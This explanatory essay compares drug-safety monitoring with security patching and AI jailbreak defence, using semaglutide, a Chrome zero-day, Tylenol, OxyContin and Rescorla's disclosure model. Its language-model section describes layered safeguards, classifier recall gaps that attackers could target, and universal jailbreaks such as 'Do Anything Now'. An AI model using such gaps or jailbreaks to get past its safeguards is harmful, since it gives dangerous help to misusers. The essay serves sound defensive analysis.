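# Learning from deployment when attackers adapt: vulnerability disclosure, bug bounties and post-release jailbreaks

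## What changes when someone is looking for the failure?

Learning from deployment means making a product safer by studying what goes wrong after its release. A maker releases the product, somebody observes failures in use, specialists diagnose the cause, and the maker repairs the product or changes its instructions. The repaired product is a new release, so the cycle starts again.

Makers need the loop because tests before release only sample the conditions of real use. Medicine has an organised version called pharmacovigilance, which collects and analyses reports of harm from medicines after they go on sale. Software companies follow the same loop when they issue security updates, as do companies that run AI chatbots when they learn that users have found a way to get dangerous help from a model. Nobody deliberately causes a drug's side effects, but software and AI companies face adaptive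 adversaries, who look for failures on purpose and change their methods in response to defences. These adversaries can interfere with every step of the loop.

### A rare side effect

Semaglutide, the active substance in the diabetes and obesity medicines Ozempic, Rybelsus and Wegovy, was first authorised in the UK in 2018. Before a drug goes on sale, its maker usually studies it in only about 500 to 3,000 people, and for fairly short periods, according to a review by Berlin, Glasser and Ellenberg. FDA's *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration monitors drugs after they go on sale because studies of that size cannot reveal every side effect.

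The side effect of semaglutide found in this case was NAION (non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy), in which the front of the optic nerve loses part of its blood supply and the patient suddenly loses vision, usually in one eye. The European Medicines Agency announced its conclusion in *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025). Large studies of adults with type 2 diabetes suggest that semaglutide roughly doubles the risk, adding about one case per 10,000 people who take it for a year.

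A trial of 3,000 people lasting a year would therefore produce 0.3 extra cases on average, and usually none. It would also produce cases unrelated to the drug. *Semaglutide (Wegovy, Ozempic and Rybelsus)* (2026), from the British regulator, the MHRA, cites background rates of 11.4 to 82 per 100,000 a year among people with type 2 diabetes, or 0.3 to 2.5 cases in the same trial. A trial that size could not distinguish the drug's effect from these background cases, and detecting it took years of ordinary prescribing.

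The European committee reviewed laboratory studies, clinical trials, post-release reports and the medical literature to diagnose the problem. British advisers noted conflicting findings in the literature but accepted the recommendation. The fix was to add to the product information that NAION is a very rare side effect, that a patient who suddenly loses vision should get help at once, and that treatment should stop if a doctor confirms the condition.

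This process is slow, and adding a warning to the leaflet doesn't remove the side effect. But the warning doesn't change how the drug harms the optic nerve, so next year's cases will arise in the same way as last year's, and each further year of use improves the estimate.

### A browser flaw

In security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do something it should not. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change the maker issues after release to remove the flaw or block its use.

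A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor has not fixed because it does not yet know about it. Definitions vary, however, which affects how many zero-days people count. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. In *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks*, the journalist Tarre (2026) applies the term to any flaw that attackers exploit before a public patch exists, even if the vendor already knows about it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and vendors handle reports of flaws, lists three common definitions of "zero-day exploit" in *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*.

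In mid-March 2025 the security company Kaspersky noticed a wave of infections among its customers. Kaspersky's *Operation ForumTroll* describes emails to Russian media outlets, universities and government bodies that posed as invitations to a real academic forum. Clicking the link in Google's Chrome browser was enough to infect the computer. The exploit bypassed Chrome's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Kaspersky reported the vulnerability to Google on 20 March, according to Security Affairs' *Google fixed first Chrome zero day in 2025*, and Google released a patch on 25 March.

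This loop was years shorter than semaglutide's, and Kaspersky judged that the patch blocked the whole attack. But the attackers had made each step harder than its medical counterpart.

After a drug is released, its use also tests its safety. If a million people take it for a year and nothing turns up, any serious harm is probably rare. The same inference fails for the Chrome flaw, which was present in the latest version of the browser without ordinary users seeing any sign of it. Attackers chose when to exploit it and whom to harm. Release had also given them a copy of the browser to study in private for as long as they liked.

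Observation suffers more, because attackers can hide what they do. The Record reported that the attackers sent each target a personal link that worked only briefly, probably to make the attack harder to investigate. Their website also checked each visitor before attacking. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* suggests that the check was meant to distinguish real people using real browsers from automated mail scanners. By the time Kaspersky's researchers began their analysis, the site was redirecting visitors to the genuine forum's home page. The researchers traced the group's malware back to 2022 and discovered earlier attacks in Russia and Belarus only after they had caught this one.

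Drug regulators also miss a great deal. By August 2025 the MHRA had received three reports of suspected NAION with semaglutide, while pharmacies had dispensed roughly 10.2 million packs in five years. If a pack lasts about a month, that is some 850,000 patient-years, and the European estimate would imply around 85 extra cases. This calculation is crude, because the estimate is for people with diabetes and many of these patients took the drug to lose weight, but it suggests that most cases were never reported to the regulator. However, no one is deliberately hiding these cases or will try to hide more of them if the regulator gets better at finding them.

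Attackers hide their attacks, which makes even careful counts hard to interpret. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Look What You Made Us Patch* that Google's threat intelligence group tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Tarre notes that the figures cover only what Google has tracked and may change as older incidents come to light. The drop from 100 to 78 could mean fewer attacks or better-hidden ones, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

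Diagnosis was incomplete in the Chrome case for a related reason. The attack needed two exploits, one to run code inside the browser and one to escape the sandbox, and Kaspersky obtained only the second. Getting the first would have meant waiting for a new wave of attacks while users stayed at risk. A drug regulator who waits for better evidence also leaves people exposed, but can count on more cases arriving. The Chrome attackers had already emptied the site, and this investigation gave Google no way to find the flaw that the missing exploit used.

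A patch can also reveal the flaw to anyone who reads it. Two days after Google patched Chrome, Mozilla (2025) fixed a similar flaw in Firefox, which its developers had found by looking for the pattern that had just come to light in Chrome. An attacker can reason the same way from the same patch and use the result against anyone who has not yet updated. Google therefore withholds some information. Its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the notice for a July update with 370 security fixes, says that details of a bug may stay restricted until most users have the fix, which takes days or weeks to reach them. Kaspersky likewise delayed its technical account. The European regulator could warn everyone about NAION at once, because no one could use the warning to cause more cases.

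How quickly users install a fix matters for the same reason. CERT/CC says one goal of responding to a vulnerability is to reduce the number of vulnerable copies in use as quickly as possible.

Attackers can also try again after a patch. The Chrome patch closed one way in but did not change the group's targets or aims. In October 2025 the group returned with emails that posed as messages from a scientific library and offered political scientists and economists a plagiarism report on their work. This campaign used no browser flaw and relied on the victim downloading and opening a file. The group seems to have been preparing this second route all along, rather than in reaction to the patch. Kaspersky's *Operation ForumTroll continues* reports that the attackers registered the false library's web address in March 2025, and that their copy of the real library's home page carried traces of a visit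 in December 2024, months before anyone caught the Chrome exploit.

### The layers around a language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, has learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text. Some of what it could write would help people do serious damage, so developers add safeguards, which are measures that stop the model from giving dangerous help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document the company published with a family of models that July, describes a typical set of safeguards in some detail.

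The innermost layer is refusal training. OpenAI trains the model on examples of dangerous requests until it declines them, but too much of this training can make it refuse harmless requests as well, such as ordinary biology homework. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive. On OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the family, avoided unsafe answers on 94.3% of the most severe requests and needless refusals on 98.9% of the harmless ones.

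Safety classifiers are automated systems, separate from the model, that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. One type monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If the pattern looks dangerous, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until another check determines whether it can continue. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for sensitive topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It passes anything relevant to a slower, more capable model, which compares it with a list of threats and can block the answer.

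OpenAI reports the recall of this monitoring, which is the share of high-risk items it catches, on a deliberately difficult test set. For biology, recall was 87.7% on users' prompts, 89.7% on the model's answers and 94.8% overall. For cybersecurity, it was 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. "Overall" seems to count a case as caught if either check catches it. If so, and if the two checks missed cases independently, overall recall would be nearly 99% for biology and 95% for cybersecurity. The reported figures are well below that, and in cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as answers adds only 0.8 percentage points. The two checks therefore tend to miss the same cases, and an attacker searching for a gap will look for those cases.

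The remaining layers work over longer periods. Automated systems look for unsafe patterns across conversations that would not be clear from any single exchange. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review, restrict, suspend or ban it. Verified researchers can apply for looser settings, so that classifiers don't repeatedly block the work of people who defend computer systems for a living.

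A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The Washington think tank CNAS recounts in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that early jailbreaks were trivial to find. The best known, "Do Anything Now", was a passage of text that users of the first ChatGPT could attach to almost any forbidden request, whether about weapons, hacking or sex. A jailbreak that works on many different requests without being redesigned for each is called universal. Other jailbreaks work for only one request or a handful. Developers responded by adding classifiers alongside refusal training, so that a harmful request had to get past several systems instead of one.

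Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each exchange, the work becomes slow and expensive, and the model performs worse. A universal jailbreak avoids these problems. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take a lot of time and effort.

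A jailbreak corresponds fairly well to an exploit, but the underlying vulnerability is harder to locate. Google's engineers could find the oversight in Chrome's code and correct it. A language model has no line of code that separates what it should refuse from what it should answer. It learns that boundary from examples, and CNAS argues that no set of examples can define it perfectly, so some of it always remains open to attack. Developers can retrain a safeguard on known jailbreaks, but this is less precise than correcting a program.

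### Accidental, adaptive and strategic causes

Semaglutide's effect on the optic nerve is an accidental cause of failure. It does not depend on what regulators know or do, so a fix that works will keep working.

Bacteria adapt to antibiotics without intending to. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply, so it becomes less effective with use. Its past success is then a poor guide to its future success, much as in security. But bacteria cannot plan, so they do not study a new drug before its launch or hold back their resistance until it matters most. A laboratory can also measure their resistance directly by culturing a sample from a patient.

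The people behind the Chrome attack acted strategically. Such attackers can prepare before a repair exists, keep a working method in reserve, choose when to use it and behave innocently while someone is watching. Evidence about them therefore depends partly on what they were willing to show.

A product can fail from more than one of these causes, and the cause determines which measurements are useful. When a chatbot gives bad advice to a user in distress, the failure is usually an accident. To forecast failures in everyday use, OpenAI takes past conversations with an older model, has the new model write a new final reply to each, and counts the replies that break OpenAI's rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating the older model and comparing the result with that model's real traffic, the rates were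 typically off by a factor of 1.2. That is reasonably accurate, but it depends on future users asking roughly the same things as past users.

Someone trying to break the new model won't behave like an ordinary user. For jailbreaks, OpenAI uses a different test, built from its own red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Simulated attackers probe, adapt and escalate during a conversation, and the score is how well the model resists in the worst case, for attackers with small and large budgets. An average over ordinary conversations would be a poor measure of this resistance, because an attacker needs to find only one case where the model fails.

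## What does drug safety monitoring assume that security cannot?

Drug regulators rely heavily on evidence from ordinary use, which is good evidence for their purposes. In *Regulation and Prequalification*, the World Health Organization counts both detecting and preventing harm as part of pharmacovigilance. All of this work depends on assumptions about where harm comes from, which usually hold for drugs but fail in different ways when someone is trying to cause harm.

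### From a report to a withdrawal

Drug safety monitoring usually starts with a spontaneous report, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient notices something bad after a treatment and tells the regulator or the manufacturer. In the US these people report voluntarily, but a manufacturer that receives a report must normally pass it on to FDA, according to FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*. FDA processed about 6 million reports a year, on products from vaccines to pet food, in seven databases that it began replacing with a single system in March 2026. For medicines in the European Union, EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) lists 1,765,581 reports in 2025, including follow-ups to earlier ones.

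A single report is weak evidence that a drug caused harm, because it may list five drugs and three reactions without connecting any drug to any reaction, and the FDA does not verify the cause. Widely used drugs also appear in many reports simply because many people take them. The FDA therefore warns against using the reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

Regulators look for signals, which EMA's *Signal management* defines as information about an adverse event that a medicine may have caused and that needs further investigation. Software flags reactions that are reported unusually often with a particular drug. European regulators also keep a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause, and they look at reports of those conditions regardless of the statistics.

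Most potential drug safety signals lead to no action. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed 1,201 of them, and its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, including some that national regulators had found. Twenty-six led to a change in the product information, about one for every 68,000 incoming reports, and one led to a formal EU-wide review. Routine monitoring was enough for 12, and the committee was still working on the other 21 at the end of the year.

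When a warning is not enough, regulators can restrict a product or take it off the market. The chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq went through all these stages in 15 weeks. According to FDA (2025), US agencies recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over on 9 May 2025. On 6 August the FDA lifted the pause but narrowed the approved use and strengthened the warnings, and on 22 August it suspended the licence. By then it had reports of 21 hospitalisations and three deaths. It attributed one of the deaths directly to the vaccine because a test had found the vaccine strain in the patient's spinal fluid. The FDA revoked the licence in January 2026 at the request of the maker, Valneva (FDA, *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation*, 2026). Valneva still lists approvals in Europe, Canada, the UK and Brazil, so regulators can disagree about how to respond to a known hazard.

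The cholesterol drug cerivastatin is an older case with larger numbers. Bayer launched it in the US in 1998 and withdrew it in August 2001, after reports linked it to rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys. Press accounts at the time gave 31 deaths in the US, 21 elsewhere, and 385 non-fatal cases among some 700,000 American users. At the US rate of one reported death per 23,000 users, the expected number of deaths in a trial of 3,000 people would have been about 0.13.

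The reports also showed who was most at risk. Twelve of the 31 Americans who died had been taking gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats, and many of the dead had been on the highest dose. According to *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments*, reviews of the FDA's reports put cerivastatin's death rate at 16 to 86 times that of other statins. The wide range shows that the data are rough, but even a 16-fold difference is too large to blame on sloppy reporting.

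Spontaneous reports are much less effective at revealing a drug's harm when that harm is also common among people who don't take the drug. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in September 2004 after a clinical trial found that long-term users had twice the heart attack risk of people on a placebo. *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* (Mayor, 2005) reported an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease in the US since the drug's launch in 1999. A doctor who sees an older patient with a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. These cases blended in without anyone disguising them, so pharmacovigilance can miss a great deal of harm even when all its assumptions hold.

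### Five assumptions and an attacker

**The failure rate does not depend on whether anyone is monitoring it.** Cerivastatin damaged muscle at the same rate whether or not the FDA was reading adverse event reports. If reports rose, regulators could look for the cause in prescribing or reporting habits. The FDA, for example, thinks the growth in its total number of reports is probably due to better reporting.

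Attackers react when a company installs a new detector. They may give up, switch to a method that it misses, or slow down enough to stay below its threshold. The number of detected attacks falls in each case, so it is as ambiguous as Google's zero-day counts. Better monitoring of a drug normally produces more reports, but better monitoring of attackers could raise or lower the number of attacks detected.

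Drug safety monitoring assumes that future use will resemble past use, which is only roughly true. The FDA notes that patients are more varied than trial participants, have more illnesses, and often take a drug for longer. Doctors also start prescribing drugs to new groups, as they did when they began prescribing semaglutide, a diabetes drug, for weight loss. But prescription data reveal such shifts, and the new patients were not seeking out a drug likely to harm them, as attackers seek out weaknesses in a system.

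Attackers deliberately pick unusual cases. If a safeguard has handled a billion ordinary requests correctly, an attacker's best chance is a request unlike any of them. As the record grows, we learn more about how the safeguard treats ordinary users, who are not the people it is meant to stop.

**The people who see a failure have no reason to hide it.** Patients and doctors fail to report most side effects because they are busy or don't suspect the drug. Patients generally want the harm to stop, and some report it themselves. In 2025, 113,300 of the European reports came directly from patients and other consumers.

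Medicine already has one party with a motive to play down bad news, the drug manufacturer. *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts how Psaty and colleagues examined internal Bayer documents that came out in litigation. The documents indicated multiple cases of harm from cerivastatin combined with gemfibrozil within three to four months of cerivastatin's US launch. The drug stayed on sale for about three more years. Regulators address this motive by imposing legal reporting duties and by taking reports directly from doctors and patients, so that the manufacturer does not control the only channel.

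That second channel mostly disappears when someone misuses an AI model. A user who gets dangerous help from a chatbot has no reason to complain, because he got what he wanted. Any victim is someone else, who may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The developer is left with its own logs, whatever investigators find afterwards, and reports from researchers who deliberately looked for the failure.

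**Publishing the hazard does not increase it.** The FDA's new system publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter, and the EMA's public website covers 4,525 active substances. Publicity can still do harm in medicine. It prompts people to report events they would otherwise have ignored, which distorts comparisons between drugs, and it frightens patients who are taking something useful. After the cerivastatin withdrawal, worried users of other statins flooded their doctors with calls. But reading about rhabdomyolysis does not cause it. In security, attackers can learn where to look from a description of a software flaw, and people dispute whether publication helps them more than it helps defenders.

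**A repair does not provoke a new hazard.** Patients who lost access to cerivastatin could move to one of five other statins, all with a much lower risk of muscle damage. Some may have stopped taking statins altogether and lost the benefit, but regulators can anticipate that kind of harm. Withdrawing cerivastatin did not make the other statins riskier. But attackers keep their aims when a company blocks one method, as the group behind the Chrome attack did, and will use another if the goal is worth the extra effort.

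### What three million clean uses prove

The statistical rule of three makes the difference easier to see. Suppose people use a product n times, and each use fails independently with probability p. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small.

A clean record makes high values of p implausible, though it doesn't prove that p is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05 gives np = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n.

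If there are no cases of a side effect in a trial of 3,000 people, the bound on its risk is one in 1,000, about ten times the extra yearly risk of optic nerve damage from semaglutide. With no events in 3,000,000 independent uses, the bound falls to one in a million.

The calculation assumes that every failure is recorded. If only a fraction r of failures is recorded, the bound becomes 3/(rn). Based on the rough UK figures for semaglutide, three reports against perhaps 85 extra cases, r would be about 3.5%. Three million uses with no reports would then rule out only failure rates above about one in 35,000, instead of one in a million. Medical researchers can estimate r by comparing reports with the health records of large groups of patients. In security, an attacker who hides successful attacks controls r and will keep it as small as possible.

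Suppose an AI safeguard has handled three million requests without a known failure, and the record is complete. Suppose also that one input defeats the safeguard, and that ordinary users enter it by accident about once in ten million requests. The expected number of failures in the record is then 0.3, and the chance of seeing none is e⁻⁰·³, or 74%. The upper bound of one failure in a million requests is also correct, because the true accidental rate is a tenth of that.

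Once somebody finds the input, they can send it again, and for them the failure rate rises from one in ten million to close to 100%. They can also share it, so the safeguard might fail thousands of times the next day without any change to the product. Those failures would not be independent, because they would all come from the same discovery.

The record of three million clean uses also provides very little evidence of how hard the input is to find. Someone trying ordinary requests at random would need ten million on average, or nearly four months at one a second. But attackers can learn from failed attempts. If each answer let them rule out half of the remaining possibilities, 24 attempts would be enough, because 2²⁴ is about 17 million. A real search is unlikely to be that efficient, but the number of attempts needed could still be anywhere from a couple of dozen to ten million.

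A better approach is to count attackers instead of uses, even though there are far fewer of them. If 30 independent teams with similar skills each spent a month trying to break a safeguard and all failed, the rule of three would put the next such team's chance of success below about 10%. This bound applies only to teams like the first 30, with the same tools and a month to try, and only if any team that succeeded would have admitted it.

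A clean record in deployment can provide some of this evidence if many capable people have had good reasons to attack the product for years and a successful attack would be hard to miss. Such a record is reassuring because of what we know about the attackers, and having more ordinary users doesn't add to that reassurance.

### Bacteria search blindly

Antibiotic resistance falls between a side effect and an attack. The drug's failure rate changes in response to its use, but bacteria become resistant through random mutation, so the statistical methods used for accidents still apply.

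In tuberculosis, resistance to the drug isoniazid arises in very roughly one bacterium in a million, and resistance to rifampicin in one in 100 million. A badly infected lung can contain hundreds of millions of bacteria, so either drug alone is likely to leave survivors that multiply. If the two mutations are independent, about one bacterium in 100 trillion should have both. This is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once.

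AI developers also combine safeguards, hoping that an attack that beats one will fail against the next. But they can't multiply the failure rates as confidently as they could for tuberculosis drugs. A bacterium that happens to resist isoniazid is no more likely to resist rifampicin, whereas a person who gets past one safeguard can use what they learned to plan an attack on the next. Safeguards can also fail on the same inputs, as the overlapping misses of OpenAI's two classifier checks suggest.

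Most of the other assumptions hold for bacteria. Bacteria can't learn from published resistance figures, for example, so hospitals can share the figures freely. But fixes can stop working quickly. Doctors began using methicillin around 1960 against staphylococci that had become resistant to penicillin, and British researchers reported methicillin-resistant strains in 1961.

Health authorities have responded by asking doctors to reserve certain antibiotics for infections that nothing else will cure, since every use gives resistance another chance to spread. A warning about rhabdomyolysis needs no such limit, because repeated use doesn't make it less effective.

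### Tylenol

Medicine has sometimes faced people who caused harm on purpose. In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking cyanide-filled capsules of Extra-Strength Tylenol, a common painkiller. The poisoned bottles came from different factories, so investigators concluded that someone had tampered with them after they reached the shops. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, recalled about 31 million bottles. Nobody has been convicted of the murders.

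Millions of people had taken Tylenol safely for years. This was sound evidence about the drug's safety, and it remained sound after the poisoning deaths because the drug had not changed. But it didn't show whether a stranger could open a bottle in a shop, poison the contents and put it back unnoticed.

Local doctors and investigators connected the deaths within days. Cyanide kills fast, and healthy people hardly ever die suddenly after taking a painkiller, so a handful of cases stood out far more clearly than thousands of extra heart attacks did with rofecoxib. The poisoner also didn't try to keep the number of deaths low or spread them out, and one who did might have gone unnoticed for longer.

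In November 1982 the FDA required tamper-resistant packaging for most medicines sold without a prescription, a fix that had little to do with pharmacology. Tampering is still possible with a foil seal or a plastic band, but it takes longer and leaves traces that each customer can look for before taking anything. This monitoring happens before the harm and doesn't depend on anybody filing a report.

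In February 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule from a bottle sold with the new seals. Johnson & Johnson, which had responded to the first attack by making tampering easier to notice, now removed the part of the product that made the attack possible. It stopped selling capsules without a prescription and switched to solid tablets, which are much harder to adulterate.

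Another poisoning that year shows how an attacker can corrupt the evidence in a way that accidents cannot. A woman in Washington State killed her husband with cyanide in capsules of Excedrin, another painkiller, and doctors attributed his death to natural causes. She would collect more insurance money if his death counted as an accident, so she put poisoned bottles in local shops to make him look like a random poisoner's victim. A second person died. She manufactured failures because she wanted the authorities to find a pattern, whereas people who design monitoring systems usually worry about attackers who hide failures.

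Even so, nothing on the scale of the 1982 poisonings has followed in the US. Few people want to poison strangers, and a tamperer has to handle every bottle in person and risk being seen. Making tampering modestly harder can greatly reduce a threat like that. Added difficulty helps less when many people want to get past the safeguard, or when anyone can copy a method that works.

### OxyContin

Purdue Pharma's painkiller OxyContin contains a large dose of the opioid oxycodone, which the tablet releases slowly over many hours. People who misused the drug had found ways to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced the tablet with a version designed to make this harder, the equivalent of a security patch against one method of misuse. The active ingredient was the same, and patients who took it as directed got the same treatment.

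Cicero and Ellis surveyed people who entered treatment for opioid dependence before and after the change, and questioned some of them in more detail. Misuse of OxyContin fell substantially. Some people found ways around the new tablet, others continued to swallow it whole, and others moved to different drugs, notably heroin. The study let people explain why they had switched, which prescription counts would not reveal. But people who enter treatment are not typical of everyone who misuses opioids. The study would miss those who quit without help or who never started because the new tablet put them off.

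Alpert, Powell and Pacula compared US states. The new tablet replaced the old one everywhere at the same time, but OxyContin misuse had been much more common in some states than in others. If the reformulation pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most after 2010 in the states with the most OxyContin misuse beforehand. The researchers found this pattern and concluded that the reformulation caused a substantial part of the national rise in heroin deaths.

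It is harder to say how much the 2010 reformulation of OxyContin contributed to the rise in deaths. Heroin was also cheap and increasingly easy to get in much of the country, so deaths would probably have risen somewhat anyway. The comparison between states accounts for causes that affected all of them equally, but it doesn't rule out that heroin dealers expanded fastest in the states where OxyContin misuse was high, perhaps because they saw customers there. Even that expansion would be partly connected to the reformulation if some of those customers were looking for a replacement. The spread of fentanyl, a far more potent opioid that dealers mixed into heroin, makes it harder still to attribute deaths in later years to the reformulation.

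Suppose the new tablet makes a group of people give up OxyContin, and a share s of them switch to a drug that is k times as deadly, while the rest stop altogether. Deaths in the group are then multiplied by s × k. If the replacement is three times as deadly, the repair saves lives only if fewer than a third of the group switch to it. The repair could therefore lead most of the group to stop altogether and still increase deaths.

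This leaves out people who never begin to misuse opioids because the tablet is less attractive. Counting them makes the reformulation look better, but that benefit arrives slowly, while people already dependent may switch to other drugs within weeks. A study that stops after two or three years will tend to record more of the harm than the benefit. Supporters and critics of the reformulation can both be right about the period they have in mind.

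Ordinary drug monitoring would have recorded the repair as a success, because it follows one product at a time and would have shown less misuse of OxyContin. Deaths from heroin would not appear under OxyContin, and heroin has no manufacturer to collect reports about it. Whether the repair made people safer depends on total overdose deaths across all opioids, compared with what would have happened without it. Security teams have the same difficulty when attacks on a patched flaw stop. They need to know whether the attackers gave up or went elsewhere, and monitoring the patched product is unlikely to show which.

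## Does finding and fixing flaws use them up?

Security can improve even if attackers respond to every patch, as long as each patch leaves them fewer flaws to find. A program contains a limited number of flaws, so as defenders remove them, attackers should need longer to find another. Security researchers call this depletion. Without it, a patch fixes one flaw but doesn't make the next one harder to find.

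Depletion protects users only if defenders remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. It is therefore useful to measure how often a second party independently finds the same flaw, which is called rediscovery. If rediscovery is common, an attacker would probably soon have found a flaw patched today. Rare rediscovery means that attackers and defenders are mostly finding different flaws, so a great many must remain.

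### Paddy and Brian

The computer scientist Ross Anderson thought attackers had much better odds than defenders. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he imagined Paddy, who wants to break into a British Army computer for the Irish Republican Army, and Brian, who has to find the bugs in the computer's software first. If the software has a million bugs and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, testers will find a bug about every 1,000 hours.

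Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year, so he expects to find one bug. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10,000,000 hours of testing a year, so he expects to find about 10,000. The chance that Paddy's bug is among them is 10,000 in 1,000,000, or 1%. Anderson gave Brian's total as 100,000 bugs and the chance as 10%, both ten times what his own assumptions imply. The corrected figures make his argument stronger. At this rate, Brian would need about 69 years to have an even chance of finding any particular bug.

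Fixing everything Brian found in ten million hours of defensive work would hardly slow Paddy, the attacker. With 990,000 bugs left, he would need about 1,010 hours to find his next one, instead of 1,000.

Anderson looked for ways around this problem. The fact that only some bugs matter for security doesn't help much. If 1% of them do, Paddy needs 100 times as many hours to find one, but Brian still finds only 1% of the dangerous bugs. Paddy could get the extra hours by recruiting helpers or trading with other attackers. Removing many bugs with one change helps more. If half of the dangerous bugs were stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) might eliminate that entire half. Engineers could also make the security-critical part of a system small enough to search thoroughly,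 but Anderson expected vendors to resist because this would make applications harder to write.

The example assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. Suppose the software also has 1,000 easy bugs, each of which shows up once in 1,000,000 hours. Paddy then finds a bug every 500 hours, and half of his finds are easy ones. In his first year Brian removes practically all the easy bugs, so Paddy's next find takes about 1,010 hours, twice as long as before. Brian's second year adds only about ten more hours. Repairs can therefore make a large difference at first and then almost none, and a study could find either result depending on its timing.

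### Rescorla's break-even point

In 2004 the security consultant Eric Rescorla questioned whether the search for vulnerabilities was doing any measurable good. His paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* compares two ways a flaw can become public. In the first case, a well-meaning researcher finds it and tells the vendor, which announces the flaw and releases a patch. Attackers learn about it from the announcement and break into computers whose owners haven't installed the patch. In the second case, an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it in secret until somebody notices. The vendor then announces it, and the same public attacks follow. The second case is worse by the amount of harm the secret attacks do.

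But a researcher who finds a flaw could also say nothing. The flaw then does harm only if an attacker rediscovers it. Let p be the probability of that, S the cost of the secret attacks, and A the cost of the attacks after an announcement. Telling the vendor costs A for certain, while silence costs p × (S + A) on average. Telling the vendor is therefore cheaper only if:

p > A / (S + A)

If public attacks would cost $100 million and secret ones $25 million, the break-even probability is 100/125, or 80%. It falls to 50% if secret attacks would also cost $100 million, and to 10% if they would cost $900 million. Rescorla assumed that anyone who rediscovered the flaw would be an attacker, which biases the calculation in favor of disclosure.

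The answer also depends on how quickly people install patches. If automatic updates cut the cost of public attacks from $100 million to $10 million, and secret attacks still cost $25 million, the break-even probability drops from 80% to 29%. The calculation also changes when attackers are already using the flaw, as they were when Kaspersky reported the Chrome attack, because a patch then stops ongoing attacks.

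To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. The chance that someone rediscovers a given flaw is then at most the share of all flaws that anyone ever finds. If people find fewer flaws each year, the supply is probably shrinking and that share is substantial. A steady rate suggests that so many flaws remain that rediscovery must be rare.

Rescorla took his data from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. He counted the flaws found each quarter after release in four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant decline. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

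When Rescorla pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs, discoveries did fall as the flaws aged. But pooling exaggerates the fall, since a program released in 2000 could not have had a ten-year-old flaw by 2003, when his data ended. Even with that exaggeration, depletion was slow. He gives the half-life of a flaw as about 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another, while his exponential curve implies 2.8. Severe flaws disappeared slightly more slowly than the rest.

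He cites an earlier study of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, which found that bugs of all kinds lasted 1.8 years on average. His own curve implies that security flaws last about four years on average. The longer lifetime is plausible because an ordinary bug often causes a visible failure in normal use, while a security flaw may do nothing until someone deliberately triggers it.

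Even if attackers eventually rediscovered every flaw, silence would postpone the harm, and economists usually give future harm less weight than present harm. With a discount rate of 3% a year, Rescorla calculated that discovery by an attacker would have to cause at least 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher for disclosure to be worthwhile. At 12% a year, it would have to cause 52% more. He doubted that secret attacks added that much harm, partly because some observers thought flaws stayed secret for only about a month.

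Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not show enough improvement to justify the effort of finding flaws, and suggested shifting some of that effort to responding to known ones. That is a reasonable reading of weak data, but it doesn't rule out a decline in the rate at which flaws were found. His FreeBSD sample had only 39 flaws, so he could have missed even a fairly large decline. He also had no measure of how hard people were searching.

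Critics challenged the assumption that people find flaws in random order. Cramer (2004), replying on the Bugtraq mailing list, pointed out that discoveries come in clusters. Once people learn about a new type of flaw, they look for it in old software. This was happening with cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in the browser of someone visiting a trusted website. When people search this way, several may find the same examples at about the same time.

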